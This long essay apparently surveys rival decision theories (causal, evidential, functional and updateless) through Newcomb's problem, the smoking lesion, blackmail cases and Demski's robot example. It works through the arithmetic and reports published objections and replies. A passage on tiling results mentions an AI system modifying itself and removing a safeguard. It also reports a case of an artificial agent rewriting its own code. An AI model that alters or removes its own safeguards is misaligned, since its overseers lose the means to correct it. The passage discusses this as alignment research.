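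In the argument about general adoption, EDT's defenders could demand a case in which its followers all have accurate beliefs and still do badly. This is such a case, and it requires only a prisoner who can predict himself, whereas XOR blackmail requires a remarkable predictor. The 86.7% figure is accurate for a population of payers, and relying on it leaves them $1,090 poorer. EDT also fails the self-endorsement test here. Before the first flash, John's chance of torture is 50% whether or not he is a payer, so a follower of EDT who could choose a rule then would choose never to pay. CDT passes all three tests in this case.

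### Making oneself irrational

Causal theorists still have to respond to Carl's wish to be rid of their rule. Parfit's defence of the self-interest theory gives them a model. On this theory, the man in the desert should become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him, but it doesn't follow that paying the driver is in his interest once he is safely home. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The case of the threat-fulfiller makes the point harder to resist. If someone ignores his threat, he will hurt himself and gain nothing by carrying it out, however sensible it was to acquire the disposition.

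On this view, Carl acts rationally on Monday when he turns himself into a one-boxer, which will make him rich, and irrationally on Wednesday when he leaves the $1,000 behind.

Simon Burgess gives similar advice by dividing Newcomb's problem into two stages. Until the predictor has all her information, a person can still influence her and should commit to taking one box. After that, anyone who hasn't committed should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess, and James Joyce in conversation, accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. The inconsistency isn't especially mysterious on a causal view, because what a person can influence changes once the predictor has all her information, and the best choice may change as a result.

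### Must a correct rule endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. They write that a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible deserves praise for revealing its flaws but is a weak candidate for the truth about rational choice. They imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children for fear that the children will adopt the "correct" theory and do worse in life.

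The objection can show without begging the question that Carl should switch, because CDT's own formula yields the $979,000. But a causal theorist can dispute the step from "another rule would be better to have" to "this rule is wrong about which acts are rational". Parfit had already blocked that step for the self-interest theory. His remark about what schools should teach also answers the point about textbooks, since a theory of rational acts needn't be the best one to teach children.

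Lewis's objection to inductive methods that rate a rival as more accurate doesn't carry over to decision rules, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares. Adopting a different decision rule changes what predictors put in boxes, whereas adopting a different inductive method doesn't change the colour of the swans. When Carl judges that he would do better with another rule, he still thinks its advice about Wednesday's boxes is worse by exactly $1,000.

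The requirement is also too strong without some restriction, because no rule endorses itself in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor paid people a fortune for following it and punished everyone else, a sensible follower of almost any other rule would want to switch to it.

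Some failures of self-endorsement don't require a predictor. Meacham sets aside people who expect to forget things, change their values or lapse from the rule, since a rule isn't at fault if such people would rather follow another. EDT and CDT still fail in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, within two minutes. Each piece has a utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10. She regards each decision as independent of the others, and no single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so both rules recommend accepting every piece, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule of accepting the first 100 pieces and then stopping would have given her nearly the whole apple with no penalty.

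Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which agents have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how they behave in the problem at hand. A problem that pays people for thinking alphabetically is unfair by this definition. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff doesn't depend on how an agent reaches a decision, and an agent only has to predictably take one box to get rich.

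But the dispute is over the word "predictably". A follower of CDT standing in front of the boxes can still take just one, but he can no longer cause the predictor to have expected that. In his view, the predictor has rewarded people for a disposition they had earlier, not for what they do now. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's Revenge, a case in which the demon gives a million to anyone it believes is disposed to two-box. He thinks the two cases look completely analogous. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it unfair to pay people for what they would do in some other problem, but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

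The argument from self-endorsement begs the question against a causal theorist if it relies on counting Newcomb's problem as fair. The causal reply has the same weakness, because saying that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes that taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that that charge can explain why a rule does well in one odd case when we already have other reasons to think the rule is bad, as with the alphabetical rule, but it can't be the whole argument against a new rule.

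Causal theorists can consistently deny that a correct decision theory must endorse itself, but this means giving up much of what people want from a decision theory. Someone who is choosing how to train herself, or how to build a machine that others will predict, wants to know which rule to install. CDT is a good way to choose that rule, and in these cases it recommends a rule other than CDT.

### Spohn's causal argument for one box

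Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to avoid this consequence. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to find the complaint that irrationality is being rewarded "self-pitying". His proposal keeps CDT and changes the description of the choice.

Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens at noon. Drinking seems pointless by then, so it is hard to see how a rational person could honestly intend to do it. Spohn says the mistake is to evaluate the drinking instead of the decision, which comes first and causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and some sickness, which is clearly better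 than getting neither. A person who has truly decided doesn't reconsider at noon.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the chooser's decision, or the state of mind that amounts to it, exists early enough to influence the prediction. Eells assumed that some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and concluded that one should take both boxes. Spohn replaces the unknown factor with the decision itself. Deciding on one box then causes the million to be there, so ordinary causal reasoning favours that decision.

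This doesn't commit him to refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion case. The desire to smoke does no harm there, so a person who has it should smoke. He contrasts this with a perverse variant in which the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. A rational person in that world would avoid the desire and so would not smoke.

The obvious objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating when they are already in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one box all along and only discover this by deliberating, just as people already have a settled opinion on whether there are polar bears in Africa, even if they have never considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue similarly in *The philosopher's paradox* that a decision extends over time, like a golf swing that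 needs its follow-through after the ball has gone. They also argue that a rational person's states of mind link her choice to the prediction through a common cause.

If Carl had such a commitment before the predictor studied him, Spohn can explain why he should honour it without appealing to good news. But a person who finds no such commitment, and who is still free to reconsider, is still advised to take both boxes. The proposal also doesn't cover Meacham's chooser. His predictor finished her work before he was born, so his decision can't have caused her prediction.

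## The functional reply: choose for everyone who runs the same procedure

Spohn could recommend taking one box within CDT only if the chooser had decided early enough to cause the prediction. Functional decision theory (FDT) drops that requirement, so it applies even if the predictor finished her work before the chooser was born. Under FDT, one should choose the output of one's decision procedure that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output.

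Functional decision theory grew out of Yudkowsky's first version, which he called timeless decision theory. Wei Dai responded to that version in 2009 with updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. All three are attempts to find a rule that its followers would never have reason to replace.

### Dependence on the output of a procedure

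Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays subjunctively depend on the same mathematical function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator, the other would still be pink.

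FDT treats a decision as the output of a function that takes a person's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Anyone who reasons the same way computes the same function, and so, in effect, does a predictor with an accurate model of that person. When considering a different act, a follower of CDT imagines changing only the act and what it would cause, while a follower of FDT imagines changing the function's output and everything that depends on it, including the choices of other people who compute the function.

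In symbols, let P be the agent's probabilities, G a diagram of what depends on what, and x what she has observed. A follower of CDT picks the a that maximises

E(U | do(act = a), x),

and a follower of FDT picks the a that maximises

E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The "do" stands for an intervention. CDT intervenes on the act and FDT on the output of the function. A follower of CDT takes her observation x as settled and calculates from there, while a follower of FDT uses x to identify which output she is choosing, the one for someone who has seen x. If what she sees depends on that output, she lets her observation vary with it.

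### One box and a cigarette

Yudkowsky and Soares call their agent who follows FDT Fiona. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on her function's output, so she values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as Eve does. Eve gets these numbers by treating her choice as evidence about what the box contains, while Fiona gets them from the link between her function and the predictor's model of it.

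Fiona still leaves the extra $1,000, even though this reasoning makes her nearly certain that the box is full. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function recommending it, and the predictor would have foreseen that too. She knows that nothing travels back in time, but she assumes that if her choice were different, an accurate prediction of it would also be different.

The smoking lesion takes more work. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to carriers and −$1 to everyone else, so the two groups run the function on different inputs. Fiona can't tell which group she belongs to. Suppose her aims are in fact those of a carrier, and let p be her probability of having the lesion. A carrier's 1% chance of avoiding cancer is worth $10,000 on average, and a non-carrier's 99% chance is worth $990,000. Let q be the probability that the function recommends smoking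 to non-carriers. Then

E(U | do(output = smoke)) = p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

E(U | do(output = refrain)) = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q).

The output she is choosing controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she doesn't, the output for non-carriers controls it, and both lines are the same. The probability of the lesion is p in both lines because the lesion doesn't depend on the function's output. Smoking is therefore better by 1,000p, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that this output controls her act, so she smokes.

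For a non-carrier, the same reasoning favours refraining, since smoking would cost her $1. So if everyone followed FDT, every carrier would smoke and nobody else would. The correlation between smoking and the lesion, which disappears in a population of EDT followers, would become perfect. Each carrier would get what she prefers without changing her risk. The figure Fiona relies on, the share of people with the lesion, would remain accurate.

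In the running example, everyone values smoking at +10, so everyone's function has the same inputs. FDT scores smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, just as CDT does, and everyone smokes.

### Why the two verdicts belong together

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational person couldn't consistently take one box and also smoke, because the two problems are so alike. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor reasons about what the agent will do, whereas a lesion doesn't.

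Proponents of FDT judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers would get on average. By that standard, FDT does as well as EDT in Newcomb's problem and as well as CDT in the smoking lesion.

FDT does well here because its follower already considers what would happen if everyone who computes her function gave the same answer. Two psychological twins in the prisoner's dilemma each compare a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. The ten people who win a prize only if all of them vote will all vote, provided they know that they all follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to one person over time. Someone who would love to be fit but hates each visit to the gym should treat this week's decision as the decision for every similar week.

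The smoking lesion adds little to the case for FDT over CDT, because both get the same result there. FDT does better than CDT only in problems where other people copy, predict or share the agent's reasoning, and such problems can also put it at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who makes the choice a copy of Fiona would make. Fiona, who follows FDT, always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. They consider this game unfair to Fiona, but haven't found a principled way to construct an equivalent game for Carl.

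### Acting as if one had already made a commitment

FDT's treatment of observations leads to its most disputed advice. Suppose a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and Fiona $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless Fiona pays $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that Fiona will pay. In Fiona's position, Carl and Eve would both pay once the program was running. Fiona refuses even after she receives the demand, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands.

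If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose an average of $900 each, while people who would pay lose $1,000 each. Among a million refusers, 900 would get a demand and lose $1,000,000 each, but the group would still lose $100 million less than a million payers. If the error rate were above 0.1%, Fiona would pay.

Carl could avoid this trap by committing himself early enough, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes one where he wouldn't want to commit. A blackmailer has obtained an artificial agent's original source code. The agent can now modify itself so that it will never give in, and the blackmailer will use the old code to predict whether the agent modifies itself. If the agent follows CDT, it assumes the modification won't affect that prediction. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification,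 since ignoring the demand would cost $150 million and giving in would cost $100 million. An agent that follows UDT reasons that the old code will reach the same decision about the modification as it does, so it modifies itself.

Sometimes an updateless agent pays when nobody is threatening it. In the counterfactual mugging problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100 to anyone who would have handed over the $10 after heads. Someone who sees heads can only lose by paying, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. A follower of UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

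### Finding what depends on the procedure

All these calculations take the diagram G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out which things depend on a function's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They drew an arrow from the function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none from the function to cancer in the smoking lesion. Both choices seem reasonable, but the two verdicts differ only because of that arrow.

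It isn't even clear what the arrow means. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) objects that Fiona has to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 plus 1,048 isn't 7,336. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the function had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been both empty and full. Schwarz asks why Fiona doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

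Soares and Fallenstein had already found this problem in a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. Suppose we use it to evaluate a program that always outputs "low", where high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The search can prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "medium", the result is worth 3, so it may pick medium as the best policy. This doesn't happen when the procedure evaluates itself, because if it proved that it would never adopt a policy, it would then adopt that policy, which is a contradiction.

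Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. These are reasons to expect that a method exists, but they don't give us a way to check a disputed arrow.

They would disagree most often about agents that are similar but not identical. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the opponent's choice depends on the agent's function, cooperating yields an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent's choice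 is independent, defecting is better by 1. A program that finds exact copies of the agent wouldn't determine which calculation applies.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that most predictors don't compute anything like the chooser's function. For example, a predictor might go by nationality because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between prediction and choice is then a mere correlation, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. Demski suggested in a comment on a draft that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

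He adds that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose a brain condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the box. Fiona takes both boxes. If someone instead checks for the condition and puts the money in by hand, and that person counts as a predictor, she takes only one. We can make the person gradually less sophisticated until they are only a link in a causal chain, and at some point FDT's advice must suddenly switch.

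There may also be no fact about which function a machine computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means the opposite abroad, and different functions if it means the same. Demski replied in a comment on the critique that FDT was meant as an umbrella term, so some vagueness was deliberate, and that other theories face similar problems. EDT, for example, has trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions.

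These gaps matter for general adoption because people have to know who else has adopted the rule. If one of the ten voters follows CDT and stays at home, the other nine lose $1,000 each by voting. They avoid this only if they can tell that he doesn't reason as they do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game where even perfect knowledge of the other player doesn't help. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets their own number in dollars if the total is 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person, who knows the agent can predict him, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

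### The bomb and the miserable father

MacAskill's best-known objection doesn't depend on how we draw the diagram. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in the left box only if a simulation showed the agent taking the right one. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. Nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the agent's decision function had that output, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

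MacAskill thinks this violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory: someone who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. Demski answers that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before anyone opened a box. Of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one burns and the others save $100 each. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it, and that we should judge a rule by how its followers fare across that process.

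MacAskill objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovered that she prefers hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski replied that a policy can depend on observations. The policy of choosing whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer does better than always choosing avocado, even when judged by the original probabilities.

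That answers the sandwich case, but the bomb case is harder. Demski is right about the trillion trillion people, but MacAskill was asking about the one who can see the bomb. Another commenter on the critique pointed out that the case also leaves out what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, anyone who does see one knows the prediction was wrong, and UDT recommends the right-hand box. The objection therefore works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

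Schwarz considers a milder case, where someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face blackmail again. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a fairer test is how well people do across many decision problems, however they came to face them, and by that test followers of CDT generally do better.

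In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A reader objected that if every son were certain to choose as his father did, the case would require an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the son would probably choose as his father did, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here. If they do, it is only in being more numerous, since each generation has children and is miserable as a result.

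Schwarz would rather change what people want than how they choose. Followers of CDT will stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they care about each other's sentences, and they will defy blackmailers if they are proud. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to characters, so it can be right to defect and also right to become someone who cooperates. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) goes further and argues that a decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, and that how to program an AI is a separate subject. One commenter called this winning by definition. The disagreement is partly about what the theories are for, but a person in the Bomb case must still choose a box.

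### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

Yudkowsky and Soares described FDT as reflectively stable in fair problems, but only "so far as we know". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove something similar about UDT. A set of an agent's properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, even when it can. This matters in practice because an AI system might remove a safeguard that doesn't tile. *Understanding Trust* studies two versions of UDT, which differ in how much an agent chooses at once.

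UDT 1.0 picks the best response to the current observation, which can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice and then chooses again, knowing which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of green on the other attempt is below one third, red has the higher expected payoff. It can therefore end up with $5, much as Regan's Whiff and Poof could both fail to push and get 6 instead of 10.

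UDT 1.1 chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation. It picks green for both attempts. It would also solve Regan's modified example, where the best outcome requires exactly one player to push. If both players follow UDT 1.1 and break ties in the same way, they can adopt a policy such as "push if you are Whiff, hold back if you are Poof". In both versions of UDT, the agent conditions on its choice, as EDT does, instead of intervening on it. An updateless form of EDT still gets some cases wrong.

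The proof for UDT 1.1 is short:

1. Assume that the problem is fair, in the sense that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour.
2. Take any policy on which the agent modifies itself. Some other policy produces the same behaviour without modification. A robot could pretend to rewire itself, for instance, and then act as the rewired robot would.
3. By the first step, the two policies are equally good.
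4. So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

The result still allows an agent to modify itself when it expects to do equally well either way. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation. It never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee, which any realistic agent would have to do.

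UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but it needs stronger assumptions. The first proof assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each act it recommends also looks at least as good. This assumption excludes the case with the buttons. The paper concedes that the agent then trusts itself only because of a bold assumption that its decisions are good.

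In Demski and colleagues' other proof for UDT 1.0, the agent knows which rule it will use later but not which acts the rule will pick. The proof still assumes that the agent's separate choices won't clash, and it allows only modifications that change a single response and don't trigger others. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what it is.

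They call all these results mathematical sketches. An agent with limited computing power starts out with nearly arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so committing to whatever seemed best at the beginning would be unwise. They conjecture that UDT 1.0 could be adapted to such agents, but haven't yet proved it. UDT 1.1 needs no assumption about coordination, but they think no powerful agent could feasibly choose its whole policy in one calculation.

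## Whether a population of evidential agents can settle into a consistent state

If everyone follows EDT using the old lesion rates, those rates stop being accurate. A simple argument suggests that no other rates would stay accurate either. Suppose the lesion works by making people like smoking. If nobody smokes, smoking is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits it and the people who like it start. Once they all smoke, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion, so EDT forbids it and they stop.

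The running example has no such cycle because everyone values smoking at +10, so followers of EDT with the same figures all make the same choice, whether or not they have the lesion. If a few people do the opposite purely by accident, half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers are carriers. EDT then rates smoking 10 higher than not smoking, so everyone chooses it and the figures stay accurate.

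So the cycle arises only if carriers want something different from everyone else and cannot tell what they want. Anyone who noticed a craving would already have the evidence that smoking could give her.

### Demski's robots

Demski built an example with both features in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He had dismissed the original smoking lesion as ill-posed and wanted a version that was consistent even when everyone follows EDT.

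His agents are robots with two parts, one that holds the robot's beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with the robot's utilities to pick an act. The first part has no information about the utilities and can't observe the second part at work. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing them, and can learn about them only from what it does.

Some of the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot knows all these facts, but not which kind it is.

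| | Smokes | Refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover (always destroyed) | −90 | −100 |
| Other robot (never destroyed) | −1 | 0 |

When a smoke-lover calculates, it adds 10 for smoking, because that number is in the part that picks the act. It doesn't know that the hunter will certainly destroy it, so it multiplies −100 by the probability that it is a smoke-lover. Its scores under EDT are

E(U | smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)

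E(U | refrain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | refrain).

A smoke-loving robot prefers smoking if smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover by less than 0.1, and prefers refraining if the increase is greater. The other robots get −1 from smoking instead of +10, so they prefer refraining unless smoking lowers that probability enough to offset the loss.

Now let all robots smoke by accident at a small rate ε, and let half of them be smoke-lovers. If nobody smokes on purpose, half of the accidental smokers are smoke-lovers, so smoking isn't evidence of being one. If the next generation relies on that record, its smoke-lovers all smoke, and almost every smoker is a smoke-lover. In that generation's record, the proportion of smoke-lovers is nearly 1 higher among smokers than among non-smokers, so the smoke-lovers of the following generation all refrain, and those of the generation after that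 smoke again.

### The point of indifference

The cycle stops if only some of the smoke-lovers smoke. This requires them to be indifferent between smoking and not smoking, so smoking must raise the probability of being a smoke-lover by exactly 0.1.

Let n be the share of smoke-lovers in the population, and suppose that they smoke at k times the accidental rate. The others smoke only by accident. Then

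P(smoke-lover | smoke) = nkε / (nkε + (1 − n)ε) = nk / (nk + 1 − n).

Since ε is tiny, almost every robot refrains, and P(smoke-lover | refrain) is almost exactly n. To find the point of indifference, set the first probability equal to n + 0.1:

1. nk / (nk + 1 − n) = n + 0.1
2. nk(0.9 − n) = (n + 0.1)(1 − n)
3. k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (n(0.9 − n)) = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²).

With n = 0.5, k is 1.5. In a population of a million robots with an accidental smoking rate of 1 in 1,000, 500 of the 500,000 ordinary robots smoke, and 750 of the 500,000 smoke-lovers do. So 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with almost exactly 50% of non-smokers. A smoke-lover scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50, the same as refraining. An ordinary robot scores smoking at −1 − 60 = −61 and refraining at −50, so it never smokes on purpose. Only 250 extra smokers are needed because smoking is so rare that a small surplus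 makes it strong evidence of being a smoke-lover.

This solution fails when n is above 0.9, because the chance of being a smoke-lover can't rise from there by 0.1 without exceeding 1. Instead, a large share of the smoke-lovers must smoke, which leaves fewer of them among the robots that refrain. If they smoke with probability p, nearly every smoker is a smoke-lover, and they are indifferent when

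n(1 − p) / (1 − np) = 0.9, which gives p = 10 − 9/n.

If the share of smoke-lovers, n, is 0.95, then the probability that a smoke-lover smokes, p, is about 0.53. Of 1,000 robots, 950 are smoke-lovers, and 500 of them smoke. The 500 robots that refrain include 450 smoke-lovers, so a robot that refrains still has a 90% chance of being a smoke-lover. A commenter on the post derived both formulas and confirmed them with a simulation.

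| Share of smoke-lovers | How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover \| smoke) | P(smoke-lover \| refrain) | Average utility of smoke-lovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | about −100 |
| 0.5 | 1.5ε | 0.6 | 0.5 | about −100 |
| 0.8 | 2.25ε | 0.9 | 0.8 | about −100 |
| 0.95 | 53% of the time | 1.0 | 0.9 | about −95 |

Indifferent robots have no reason to smoke at exactly the rate that keeps them indifferent. Demski suggests that their calculations contain a little random error. If too few smoke-lovers smoke, smoking looks slightly better to most of them, so more of them smoke. If too many smoke, smoking looks worse and fewer do. The errors determine which individuals smoke, and the population stays near that rate.

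### Accurate beliefs and a worse result

A population of evidential agents can therefore have a consistent state, even in a case designed to produce the cycle. EDT passes the accuracy test in this state. 60% of the robots that smoke really are smoke-lovers, as are 50% of those that refrain.

But nearly all the smoke-lovers get −100. Under CDT they would get −90, because they would use the same probability of destruction for both acts and find smoking better by 10. That probability would stay accurate, since the share of smoke-lovers doesn't depend on who smokes. The ordinary robots refrain under either rule. So EDT fails the collective test here even though its followers' beliefs are accurate.

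The same was true of XOR blackmail, but an evidential agent could escape that problem by being updateless, that is, by choosing its policy before the letter came. Demski points out that this doesn't help the robots, because their trouble comes from their utilities, which influence their choices from the beginning, rather than from anything they learn later. If a smoke-lover chose at birth a policy of smoking, that choice would be just as bad a sign as smoking.

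A commenter suggested that the robots could choose to become CDT agents with access to their own true utilities. Demski replied that the ordinary robots would object. An ordinary robot doesn't know that it is ordinary, so as far as it can tell, its successor might love smoking and waste money on it, which would be a loss by the robot's present utilities. It would prefer to make its successor dislike smoking, but then the successor a robot wrote would reveal what that robot wanted, and smoke-lovers would have a reason to write the same thing. The commenter conceded the point. EDT agents therefore wouldn't readily switch to CDT here, even though the smoke-lovers would be better off if they all did.

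### Different payoffs, on which CDT does worse

Another commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* kept the robots but changed their utilities so that destruction no longer matters to them in itself. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it afterwards, and −90 if it survives, because smoking makes it very sick later. The other robots get −100 from smoking either way. Every robot gets 0 from not smoking. The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, and half the robots are smoke-lovers.

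A smoke-lover following CDT scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it refrains and gets 0. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that no ordinary robot would choose to smoke, so its own smoking would be a sure sign that it is a smoke-lover and won't live long enough to get sick. It therefore scores smoking at 10, smokes, and gets 10.

EDT's advantage over CDT is less secure than the comment suggests if robots also smoke by accident. A smoke-lover following EDT smokes only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. That condition holds when the other smoke-lovers already smoke on purpose. But if robots smoke only by accident, only half of smokers are smoke-lovers, smoking scores −40, and everyone continues to refrain. Both states are consistent, and EDT does not determine which one the population ends up in. EDT beats CDT in the first and ties with it in the second.

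Another comment defended CDT's advice with a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and curses evil people with itching for life. Nobody knows for certain whether they are good or evil. If half of all people are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. A good person might feel a warm glow when she imagines having the sword and conclude that she is good, but the robots have no such feelings to use as evidence. The story makes CDT's caution look reasonable, but CDT still fails to use the information in the smoke-lover's own utilities.

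Demski wanted a rule that would use this information without treating an act as a way of controlling one's own desires. He proposed scoring each act by its gain, meaning how much better it does than the alternative when we hold fixed what the act reveals. In his original example, smoking has a gain of 10 and refraining a gain of −10, so the smoke-lovers smoke. The commenter showed that the proposal fails with the altered payoffs. The gain from smoking there is 10, but the gain from refraining is 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | refrain), which is at least 40 because that probability can't exceed 0.5 in equilibrium. Demski accepted the correction.

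### Whether the robots' design makes sense

The more serious complaint is that the robots make inconsistent assumptions about themselves. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is an ordinary robot, it still counts +10 for smoking, which an ordinary robot would not get. The same commenter attributed the problem to this inconsistency and proposed that each robot evaluate every possibility using the utilities it would have in that possibility.

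Both kinds of robot then make the same calculation, so their acts reveal nothing about which kind they are, and smoking no longer falsely appears to be bad news. If half the population are smoke-lovers, smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining scores −50, so everyone smokes. This includes the ordinary robots, each of which loses 1 by smoking, because no robot can act on its actual preferences. The average is therefore −45.5, slightly worse than the −45 under CDT.

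Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and says he would prefer an example without this flaw. He defends them as a simple model of agents that don't know every input to their own decisions, which is often true of people. A commenter tried to supply a better-designed agent, which must decide whether to attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can first run a calculation, which subtracts 10 from the value of the outcome and changes its estimate of success from 50% to either 1% or 99%. If it always runs the calculation first, then attempting the mission is a sign that the estimate came out at 99%. The commenter feared that an agent following EDT would therefore skip the calculation and attempt the mission.

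Demski answered that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet run the calculation. In the rare trials where the agent went ahead without calculating, it lost 450 on average, so it will calculate first. The commenter stopped using the example as an argument against EDT, but kept it to show how badly designed an agent must be before the two rules recommend different actions.

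Given this reply, the robot case doesn't show that an agent with ordinary self-knowledge would go wrong, and the tickle defence would protect any robot that could detect its own craving. How much the case matters depends on how much of our own motivation we can't observe.

### Forecasts that remain true after people react

Economists faced a similar problem with public forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked under what conditions a forecast could come true even though people reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts that year.

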